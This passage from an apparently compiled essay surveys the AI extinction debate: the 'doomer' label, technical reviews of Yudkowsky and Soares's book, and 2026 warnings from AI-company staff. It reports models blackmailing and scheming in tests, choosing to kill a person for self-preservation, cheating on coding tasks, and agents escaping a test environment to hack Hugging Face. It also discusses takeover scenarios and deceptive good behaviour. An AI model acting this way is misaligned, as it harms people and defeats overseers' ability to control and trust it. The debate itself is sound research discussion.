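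These are legitimate reasons, but each has a weakness. TIME's editors pointed out that aviation became safe through trial and error that killed thousands of passengers, and Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence rules out that approach. The orangutan example counters the idea that machines would have a human lust for power, but not the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on such a lust. Hard-wired objectives would address that argument if anyone could write ones that a superintelligent system couldn't get around. Comparing those objectives to laws is not very reassuring, since clever people find loopholes in laws.

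Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), a summary of Andreessen's essay, reports that he calls the fear of human extinction from AI a "category error". He argues that AI doesn't want anything because it is mathematics and code, and evolution has not shaped it to survive. This argument has the same gap as the orangutan argument, since instrumental convergence doesn't require a system to be alive. His comparison of the AI safety movement to an apocalypse cult adds nothing to his case.

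Andrew Ng mostly avoids the label but writes at length about motives. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, he lists what people can gain from alarm, such as attention, investment and rules that burden their competitors. He concedes that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight". He also told the US Senate that some people who promote these fears are sincere. His own objection to the argument is that it amounts to "it could happen". In a passage that a reader quoted on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, he says he can't prove that AI won't cause extinction any more than he can prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to wipe us out. The comparison works against anyone who offers no mechanism for extinction. But it overlooks a difference in evidence, since companies are openly trying to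 build superintelligence and there is no comparable evidence about aliens.

### Replacing the label with the claim

To help tell disagreement from dismissal, a reader can replace the word "doomer" with the claim the labeled person made and check whether the sentence still gives a reason to reject that claim.

Tom's Guide's *'People have painted a doomer narrative'* quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, complaining on the podcast No Priors of damage from "very well-respected people who have painted a doomer narrative" and adding that "it's not helpful". If "doomer narrative" is replaced with the claim that AI might kill everyone, his complaint is roughly that well-respected people have made this claim and that doing so is unhelpful. That is a reason to wish they had kept quiet, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. It is also unclear whether this is the claim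 Huang meant, because he spoke of an "end of the world narrative" too, but Tom's Guide took him to be answering predictions of mass unemployment.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, offered more than the label in August 2025. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his post, which opens with "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks says people predicted that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. As evidence that this hasn't happened, he says that "the leading models are clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and that companies keep overtaking one another, which a runaway leader would have made impossible. These are reasons to reject the prediction, and they don't depend on the word "doomer".

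Sacks passes the test but could still be wrong. His evidence showed that no model had pulled far ahead of the others by August 2025, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he conceded "this could change". Five months later, Amodei wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next systems and might be able to build its successors by itself within one or two years. Extinction also doesn't require a single leader, because people would be no safer if five companies each had a superintelligent system that nobody could control than if only one did.

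The test applies to statements rather than people, as Huang's case shows. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*, he told the same podcast that he saw no researchers with any reasonable ability to create "god AI". That is a reason to dismiss warnings about the next decade, but it doesn't rebut the conditional claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

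It also matters which claim replaces the word "doomer". Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, said in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* that doomers "could be unintentionally aiding big tech firms", because only large companies can afford to comply with heavy regulation. This describes a drawback of heavy regulation, so it is a valid reply to "governments should regulate AI heavily", but it doesn't answer "AI may kill everyone". A reader who lets "doomer" stand for both claims could easily think Tan had refuted both.

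Accusing people of having a financial motive usually fails to show that they are wrong. Fortune (2025) reports that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by billionaires from the effective altruism movement. Even if billionaires do pay people to warn about extinction, the warnings could be correct. The same goes for attacks on the other side. Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) reports that Huang thought pessimistic messages were scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. One reader paraphrased this as "It's not helpful to me to deny me more money." That may well be true, since Huang sells AI chips, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about investment.

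Motives do matter when someone's word is the main evidence. A reader who can't follow the technical argument, and worries only because Geoffrey Hinton does, has good reason to ask what Hinton gains by expressing that worry.

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* complains that most "inside-AI doomers" know very little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come. That is a reason to trust their estimates less, but a reason to reject their claim would have to come from one of those fields. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, has offered one. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that building a virus is like assembling Lego without instructions, because the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right or it collapses. His objection might not hold for a superintelligent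 designer, but it addresses the claim itself and doesn't depend on calling anyone a doomer.

### The case for the word

Many people use "doomer" without trying to dismiss anyone. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, uses the word in its title and describes these voices as "harder to dismiss" in the line below. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Alexander defends the possibility of superintelligence against Pinker, a psychologist who doubts it. He quotes Pinker's criticism of "[Doomer scenarios]", and the square brackets suggest that Alexander supplied the phrase as a convenient name for ideas he takes seriously.

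Safety advocates have argued among themselves online about the word "doomer". One participant reported that people at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and at Constellation, a centre for safety researchers in Berkeley, commonly used it for a real cluster of views and often meant no insult. A critic of the movement defended the word on more practical grounds. He argued that people who spend tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme need a name, and that they hadn't agreed on one. Yudkowsky had given up on "AI safety" because he thought other causes had taken it over, and his replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never caught on. The critic used "doomer" because he preferred a rude name to an inaccurate one.

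The alternatives to "doomer" do have problems. An opponent of the word suggested "AI pessimist", but that would also cover Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are pessimistic about AI and scathing about talk of extinction. The same opponent had assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above 80% or so, then asked people at a party and found that their definitions varied. He preferred longer phrases, such as "people who think AI is worth worrying about". These are clumsy, but the listener knows which view the speaker means.

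The views associated with the word "doomer" tend to go together, but only loosely, as the overlapping answers to Severin Field's survey of experts show. The word is a reasonable shorthand for someone who shares most of MIRI's views, but it is misleading for the many researchers who share only one or two of them.

"I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei said on a podcast in July 2025, as Lichtenberg reports. But in the same interview he called certain doomers' arguments that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense" and "intellectually and morally unserious". Zvi Mowshowitz, who also writes about AI risk, objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei is "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly" to look like the sensible middle. This objection is fair about the podcast and the opening of Amodei's essay, which makes the charge of quasi-religious thinking before giving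 any argument. It is less fair about the rest of the essay, where Amodei sets out the pessimists' reasoning and explains which step he rejects.

### "Denier" and "accelerationist"

Some safety advocates call their critics "AI risk deniers", though the insult may be rare. One participant in the online discussion imagined critics answering any complaint about "doomer" with "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers", but when asked whether anybody had really done so, he could remember only a single meme. Calling LeCun a denier conveys that he thinks AI won't kill everyone, but gives him no reason to change his mind. The word also recalls climate change denial, and so implies a scientific consensus, which AI researchers don't have about extinction. "AI risk sceptic" describes the same people without implying a consensus.

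"Accelerationist" differs from "doomer" because some people chose it for themselves. Andreessen, who uses it as a description, has often posted "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, which Lichtenberg sums up as part of a belief that technology can solve all of humanity's problems. But the word is no better than "doomer" when used as an accusation. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* places Amodei between doomsday prophets and "reckless" accelerationists. Calling people reckless for wanting faster progress assumes that faster progress is dangerous, which they dispute.

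Amodei argues better than that summary does when he answers people who think a trained AI would never do anything dangerous unprompted. He points out that AI models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating, which gives a reason to reject their claim without labeling them. This evidence doesn't rebut an accelerationist who accepts the danger and thinks the benefits are worth it.

### Whether the label changes what researchers say

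One complaint about "doomer" is that it turns a belief into an identity. If someone who thinks extinction is likely comes to see herself as a doomer, and her friends are doomers too, changing her mind when the evidence changes means leaving a group. This is plausible, and it would be bad for a debate in which new evidence arrives every month. But a sceptic in the online discussion thought social media would divide people into tribes whatever words they used, and neither side produced any data.

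The AI researcher François Chollet described people whose beliefs about AI look like part of their identity. According to The Decoder, he had heard from people so sure that AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. Others had stopped because they expected AI to bring abundance. Chollet called both groups cults. But his stories are about the effects of the beliefs, and these people would presumably have stopped saving whether or not anyone called them doomers.

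The other complaint is that the label keeps researchers quiet. It angered Amodei but didn't silence him, since he published a long essay about AI's dangers six months later. But he runs a company, and a doctoral student who depends on a sceptical supervisor might react differently. The academic who told Field and colleagues about the risk of looking like a crackpot and the researchers who told Sara Hooker that they felt marginalised are closer to the student's situation. However, they were describing the drawbacks of raising the subject and didn't blame any particular word.

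Young researchers might be just as reluctant to speak up if the word "doomer" didn't exist. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne dismissed the arguments as "sci-fi" that appeals to "a certain childish style of thinking". His comment doesn't use the label, but reading it would hardly encourage a young researcher to speak up.

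No study seems to have measured how the label "doomer" affects researchers. An experiment could test this directly by asking two random groups of AI researchers whether they would sign the same hedged statement about extinction. One group would be told that critics call the signatories doomers, and the other that critics disagree with them. Both groups would know that the statement was controversial, so any difference in their willingness to sign would come from the word.

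The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the label cut the share willing to sign from 30% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

people. That is 2,500 researchers in all, nearly as many as answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023.

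## How technical readers received If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, put the case for extinction in a single text that researchers could dispute. Before then, critics had to piece the case together from two decades of essays and interviews. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who read a draft, called the book by far the clearest presentation of Yudkowsky's beliefs.

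### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky and Soares argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody understands how the systems work inside.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers wanted.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would have reason to get rid of people, and it would succeed.
4. Nobody could learn from the mistake, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.
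5. Every country must therefore stop developing superintelligence.

Developers grow a network through *gradient descent*. They start with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, give the network an example, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and nudge every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough nudges the network can write essays or computer code, but no engineer chose the numbers or can say what most of them do. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is closer to alchemy than to science, according to *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, an article on the news site Semafor (Albergotti, 2025).

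*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* bases its claim about goals on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food, because sugar contains energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, gradient descent might give a chatbot drives that lead it to please its users. If it later became clever enough to have many more options, it might find something that satisfied those drives better than pleasing users did.

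Whatever solution the AI found would probably not involve people. Soares told Albergotti that "happy, healthy, flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem". The middle of the book is a story about an AI named Sable that escapes its makers and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as one way things might go, and their argument doesn't depend on its details.

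The book's remedy resembles the worldwide shutdown that Yudkowsky demanded in Time. William MacAskill, a philosopher who criticised the book, had an AI model summarise it to keep his biases out. The summary, which he posted under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also lists a ban on research that makes AI more capable. The limit on unmonitored computing could be as low as eight specialised AI chips.

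### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would not soften it

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that people have long been reluctant to sound alarmist. He said some people might be turned off, but he thought that someone "just has to say what's actually happening" and see how the world responds.

Yudkowsky mostly seems to be saying what he believes. Zvi reports in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares put humanity's chance of survival at about 0.5–2% if someone builds superintelligence. A title saying everyone "might" die would misrepresent that view more than the actual title does. MIRI also expects plain speech to win support, but Yudkowsky's answer to Albergotti doesn't depend on that expectation.

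Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, summarises the book's chapter "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist". The chapter describes disasters, including the Titanic and Chernobyl, that people had trouble believing in even after they had begun. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers are in a similar position, with the added problem that their salaries depend on continuing their work. Ethics Unwrapped says it can't judge the technical claims but finds this account of the psychology convincing. The account explains how a field could overlook a real danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real, and people have also predicted many disasters that never came.

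The book is more hopeful than some of Yudkowsky's earlier writing. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

### Accepting the danger but not the certainty

Besides Aaronson, several people with technical backgrounds explained in detail why they disagreed. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, whose title abbreviates the book's. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, praised the book but argued with Yudkowsky online. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the longest attack on the argument itself.

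| Reader | Risk of catastrophe | Confidence that everyone dies | Argument | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Accepts | Rejects | Doubts two steps | More caution, regulation and safety research |
| Shlegeris | Accepts | Rejects | Thinks a step is missing | Incremental safety measures |
| Marcus | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects two premises | More government concern, other kinds of AI |
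| Shear | Accepts | Disagrees "quite strongly" with Yudkowsky | Rejects the assumption of a fixed goal | Systems without fixed goals |
| Barnett and colleagues | Accept lesser risks | Reject | Reject | Testing and fixing successive versions |

Only Barnett and colleagues come close to rejecting the risk itself, but researchers who think the idea is absurd have little reason to review a book about it.

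Around 2008, Aaronson agreed with most of his computer science colleagues that Yudkowsky's worries were "comically premature". He changed his mind partly because AI systems had since lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked the tests meant to evaluate them, as Yudkowsky had warned. But he is still much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares. He doubts the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Applied to people, he explains, it means that having a PhD doesn't make someone less likely to become a Nazi. If greater intelligence did tend to bring better values, a superintelligence might turn out kinder than its training alone would suggest.

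Aaronson also objects to the scenario in which the AI invents self-replicating nanotechnology that covers the earth within hours or days. He thinks there must be practical bottlenecks that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't fully considered. This is a weaker objection because everyone would still die if the AI took ten years, but the delay would matter if it gave people time to notice and fight back.

Shlegeris likes the first two parts of the book and calls them the best available explanation of misalignment for a general audience. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, but he objects that the book often omits these conditions. The unconditional claim in the title requires another premise, that nothing likely to change before superintelligence arrives will make much difference.

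Shlegeris rejects that premise. He expects that by then people will have used AI far more powerful than today's for some time, and that researchers will have seen many systems do harmful things nobody intended. During that time, researchers could reduce the risk, for example by having earlier systems help with safety research. Zvi, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that Shlegeris doesn't say what he expects to change, but this is unfair because Shlegeris's review describes these changes.

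A better reply came from a reader who had read or skimmed nearly every AI safety paper of 2024. Using the book's comparison with alchemy, he described Shlegeris's hope as going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, with AI assistance. He thought this only "moderately crazy", but crazy enough to justify a moratorium. His comparison assumes that building the first superintelligence will leave as little room for error as a moon landing, which is part of what Shlegeris disputes.

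Shlegeris also doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily kill everyone as it took over. He thinks a system barely able to take over might have to kill people to get their resources even if it preferred not to, whereas a vastly superior one might be able to spare them. An expert who thinks an AI takeover is likely may therefore still disagree with the book's title.

Gary Marcus sums up his advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, that one might come relatively soon, and that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. He rejects the claim that a machine smarter than people would inevitably try to eliminate them, partly because existing systems have shown no malice. Zvi Mowshowitz rightly answers that Yudkowsky and Soares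 expect indifference, not malice, since a machine can kill people as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

Marcus also complains that the story of Sable strings together many unlikely events. The AI has to make a biological weapon, blackmail people, have them all give in, and escape notice throughout. If a plan has five steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole plan works with probability

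0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

Zvi replies that Sable keeps several plans going and expects many of its moves to fail. Suppose it has ten such plans, and the failure of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84.

So a long list of steps doesn't make the overall outcome unlikely if the AI can keep trying. But the second calculation holds only if one plan's failure doesn't affect the others' chances. If the first failure alerted people and they began shutting down data centres, the remaining plans would be much less likely to succeed. Marcus expects people to unite and fight back in that situation, but Zvi doubts they would.

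Zvi then argues that it hardly matters who is right, because a large chance of losing to a superintelligence is reason enough not to build one. This is a sensible argument for the policy, but in making it he gives up the certainty in the book's title, which is what Marcus objected to.

Two other scientists thought the book's argument was flawed but the situation was still bad. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written a textbook on neural networks, thought the central argument had significant gaps. His main worry was that even an obedient superintelligence would be extremely destabilising, and possibly fatal, because of what people might do with it. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, disagreed with some of the reasoning but accepted about 90% of the book, and thought there were several independent arguments for its conclusions.

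### Why accepting the danger doesn't settle the remedy

Most of these readers would not support the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares demand. In the comments under his post, Aaronson asks for safety and transparency regulation and more alignment research, both of which he considers well within what politicians can discuss. Shlegeris thinks the proposed restrictions on computer chips are not very good policies to push for.

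This difference may come more from estimates of the danger than from political caution. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 98% chance of extinction. She expects modest measures to lower it to 97%, and a worldwide halt to lower it to 20%. If a campaign for a halt has a 5% chance of success, it reduces the risk by

0.05 × (98 − 20) = 3.9 percentage points,

almost four times as much as the modest measures do. A more optimistic colleague starts at 20% and expects modest measures to bring the risk down to 12%, a gain of eight points. If he thinks a halt would bring it down to 5%, the same campaign gains him only 0.05 × 15, or 0.75 points. The two could agree completely about politics and still recommend opposite strategies.

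Shear thinks it is extremely dangerous to give a superintelligent system a fixed goal, so he proposes that engineers instead build systems whose goals are stable but can change. He admits that he can't explain briefly how to do this. Yudkowsky replied that a system whose goals changed inconsistently would be in conflict with its future self. He argued that the present version would win because it could rewrite itself to be more consistent. He told Shear that if anyone formally described how such a system worked, he could formally describe how it would fail. Their exchange didn't settle whether such a system is possible. Shear doubts the argument's assumptions, so more evidence of current models misbehaving wouldn't necessarily change his mind.

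### Critics from outside the field

Some of the harshest reviews came from people without a technical background. The writer Stephen Marche, reviewing the book for the New York Times, compared reading it to spending time with annoying students on mushrooms. He also criticized the book for not defining superintelligence or intelligence, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that it defines them on pages 4 and 20.

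Collier, in *More Was Possible*, was disappointed too. She edits the magazine Asterisk and says she isn't the most qualified person to judge the book. She found it less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, and thought its argument needed AI to improve itself suddenly and explosively. Zvi answers that even Sable, the AI in the book's scenario, doesn't do this, and Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, also says the argument doesn't need a sudden jump. Harms was more complimentary about a sceptical philosophy blogger, calling the blogger smart and clearly engaged in good faith.

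The economist Robin Hanson thinks the book's argument proves too much, because it implies that almost any long-term change should end in disaster. If a mind's training is a poor guide to what it will want later, and most possible minds have little value, then even the changes that turn today's people into their distant descendants should end badly. Hanson doubts that past training is so uninformative, and he expects people to keep rewarding and correcting AI for a long time. He isn't a machine learning researcher, but his view overlaps with what Barnett and colleagues say about training.

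### How much the endorsements show

Yudkowsky and Soares list eight endorsers under "Science and Academia" on the book's website. Two of them, Aaronson and Bart Selman of Cornell University, are computer science professors. The others include an economist, a geneticist, a labour historian and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark called the book "the most important book of the decade". Selman called it groundbreaking, but he had already said publicly that he was seriously worried about AI.

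Endorsements of the book are often weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. Aaronson's reads "I'd like everyone on earth who cares about the future to read this book" and adds that he wants people to debate its ideas. In his original post, that sentence begins "So regardless of how much they agree or disagree", and he expresses doubts a few paragraphs earlier. The endorsement omits both, so someone who reads only that could easily think he was fully persuaded. Bengio's endorsement, which Zvi reproduces, praises the exploration of "these possibilities" for raising critical risks and questions, but doesn't endorse the conclusion. Shear's says the book explains in plain terms why the current path is extremely dangerous. He believes that it is, though he thinks Yudkowsky is wrong.

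Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, called the book "a sober but highly readable book on the very real risks of AI". In the comments on *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reader who used an AI model to look up his earlier opinions found a June 2023 blog post in which Schneier denied that AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement about that risk two days earlier. A long-time reader of his blog confirmed that Schneier wrote this sort of thing. He may have changed his mind by 2025, but his endorsement doesn't mention extinction.

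The list of endorsements is also selective. MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reports surprise that so many people would publicly support such a blunt title. One commenter objected that a publisher can send a book to many people and print only the praise. Someone from the book's team replied that they had sent out fairly few copies, mostly to people whose endorsement would help, and had expected several of them to disagree strongly. But some recipients never answered, and they may have disliked the book.

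In the same discussion, Shlegeris predicted that the book would persuade almost no sceptic who had already expressed an opinion on the subject. Aaronson comes closest to being a counterexample among the readers discussed here. He credits "empirical reality, plus superb writing" for his change of mind, but his views had already changed a lot before he read the draft.

### The charge that nothing could prove it wrong

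Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI systems and aims eventually to automate all work. A worldwide halt to AI development would badly hurt their business. They are open about this conflict of interest, and begin their essay by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Readers can judge their main objections without having to trust them.

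Barnett and colleagues complain that the book offers stories instead of evidence. In the chapter on why training gives AI the wrong goals, they count a roughly 800-word conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink. They find practically no research on real systems there. They want the theory to make predictions about weaker systems that researchers could check. They don't demand an example of a murderous superintelligence, which would be unreasonable.

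The book's online supplement comes closest to this. It lists six kinds of misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares think support the view that AI systems have alien drives:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed in tests.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
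- Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are distinctly human, since Hitler was a person and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They add that such behaviour is rare. Millions of people talk to AI systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in training, yet as of November 2025 hardly anyone had caught a system plotting to kill everyone.

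Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendly behaviour is weak evidence about what is going on inside it, because developers train it to seem friendly regardless. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but most people would need specific evidence before suspecting poison. If bad behaviour always counts as evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and good behaviour never counts against it, nothing could show that the theory is wrong.

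Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each holding at most two bits, or around six billion bits in total. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, which even at one bit each would hold more than 16,000 times as much information as the genome. Selection therefore shapes behaviour only loosely. They think gradient descent is closer to how a brain learns from its surroundings. For example, someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

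Barnett and colleagues' last main objection is to the idea that engineers get only one try. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet it couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AI to spend time at similar intermediate levels, where people can find problems and fix them. Their example is OpenAI, whose models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. For all these reasons, they compare the book's method to theology, a criticism they distinguish from calling it simply wrong.

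### How the book's defenders answer

The most common reply is that some arguments about future machines have to rest on reasoning rather than tests, because the relevant behaviour won't appear until the machines are very capable. Commenters made this point on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay. One wrote that if he can think of a way for a system to deceive its trainers, a smarter system might think of it too. This is a good reason to worry, but it falls well short of showing that everyone will almost certainly die. The more a claim depends on untested reasoning, the less confident anyone should be in it, and most of the technical reviewers complained about overconfidence.

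The dispute over friendly behaviour is easier to judge with some numbers. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that training gives AI alien goals or human-like ones. A friendly chatbot has a 90% chance of appearing if the goals are alien and a 99% chance if they are human-like. After meeting one, the probability of alien goals falls to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%.

In this sense, Yudkowsky and Soares can call friendliness weak evidence. A million friendly conversations with one model also aren't a million separate pieces of evidence, since they all come from the same training.

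The cookie example seems convincing because people have known many colleagues and almost none were poisoners, so they start with very little suspicion and the cookies barely change it. There is no such record for superintelligent machines, and the two sides disagree about the starting probability.

Barnett and colleagues are right that if blackmail and cheating support Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, the absence of such behaviour would have counted against it. Suppose such incidents had a 90% chance of appearing by 2025 if AI goals were alien and a 60% chance if they were human-like. Seeing them would raise the probability of alien goals from 50% to 60%, while not seeing them would have lowered it to 20%. On these numbers the theory is falsifiable, but the incidents are only modest evidence for it. If human-like goals made the incidents just as likely, as Barnett and colleagues think, they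 would be no evidence at all.

At least one defender of the book agrees with Barnett and colleagues on this point. Two months before their essay came out, Zvi conceded that the supplement's examples were not especially alien. A commenter under the essay replied that goals needn't be alien to be dangerous, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too. A machine that blackmails people for human reasons is still worrying, so the essay weakens the description of AI as "alien" more than it weakens the case for concern.

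Whether Yudkowsky and Soares predicted any of this depends partly on which prediction one considers. Aaronson credits Yudkowsky with warning decades ago about AI that lies and games its tests. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make systems this capable behave in a friendly way.

Their criticism of the evolution analogy is strong but incomplete. Gradient descent controls every number in a network, but only according to how the network behaves in training. A system whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to get high scores might act identically in training and differently afterwards. The lending example has the same weakness. Medieval merchants grew up believing that usury was a sin, yet some of them devised contracts that earned them interest under another name. Shlegeris thought the chapter's treatment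 of evolution was great but noted that it leaves out several ways the analogy fails.

The objection about iteration is probably the most serious, because Shlegeris makes a version of it despite fearing an AI takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people who enslaved young dragons would be no safer if the dragons grew up slowly, because the adults would still roast them. This analogy only restates their claim. The dispute depends on whether methods that work on weaker systems will keep working on stronger ones. If a weak system can tell that it is weak and behaves well until it no longer needs to, testing will miss the most important fault. But if problems show up early, as many have so far, engineers will have years to practise fixing them.

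Raymond Arnold, who defends the book in *The title is reasonable*, thinks its claim is probably true but is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. He suspects that many critics don't disagree with the core thesis once they read its conditions. This fits Shlegeris, who is sympathetic to the qualified version, but not Barnett and colleagues, who reject that version too.

### A prohibition without the prediction

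In October 2025, a month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its introduction lists human extinction among the possible dangers, along with economic obsolescence and losses of freedom and control, but gives no probability for any of them.

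Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell all signed the statement. Bengio also endorsed the book, in guarded words that Zvi reproduces, but Hinton and Russell are not among the endorsers on its website. That doesn't show they disliked it, since authors have to ask for endorsements and a book takes much longer to read than a short statement. Tegmark supported the book as an admirer and the statement as the institute's president.

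The statement asks for much of what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but a signatory doesn't have to think that extinction is likely or that alignment is nearly impossible. Someone could sign it solely because they accept James Koppel's argument that even a 1% chance of extinction is too high. The statement also leaves out the book's proposals that technical readers liked least, such as the restrictions on small clusters of chips. In one respect, it resembles the demand Shlegeris said he would gladly support in place of the book's thesis, that developers show an extremely low probability of extinction before they go ahead.

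## The warnings from inside the AI companies in 2026

Few reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were training the most powerful AI models when they wrote. In the summer of 2026, people who worked at the companies training those models issued two warnings. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees published a cautious petition called Pacing the Frontier. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Both warnings were about recursive self-improvement, but agreeing with the petition committed a person to much less than agreeing with Coxon.

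### The petition

Pacing the Frontier asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Pacing the Frontier had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324.

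The danger in that passage is loss of control, which would not necessarily kill anyone, so the petition is at most a hedged warning of extinction. Its demand is also modest. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a future slowdown and did not ask anyone to slow down now. Someone who thought the companies should go as fast as possible in 2026 could still sign.

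People with differing opinions signed this wording, as the comments some of them added show. Of the three comments described here, only that of Leo Gao of OpenAI is plainly about survival. Gao wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" (a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself) and that people must slow the race "to survive". Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, compared AI to electricity and wanted society to introduce it deliberately. Ethan Perez of Anthropic complained that safety teams had to rush every few months to prevent new risks, and expected them to meet problems they needed more time to solve.

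Fortune (2026) called the petition's language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that it may have been written with regulators in mind. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials' concerns had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed the petition, so their employees risked little at work by signing it.

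The petition came out the same month OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coxon said incidents like this had made him more afraid that the companies could not control what they were building.

### Coxon's resignation

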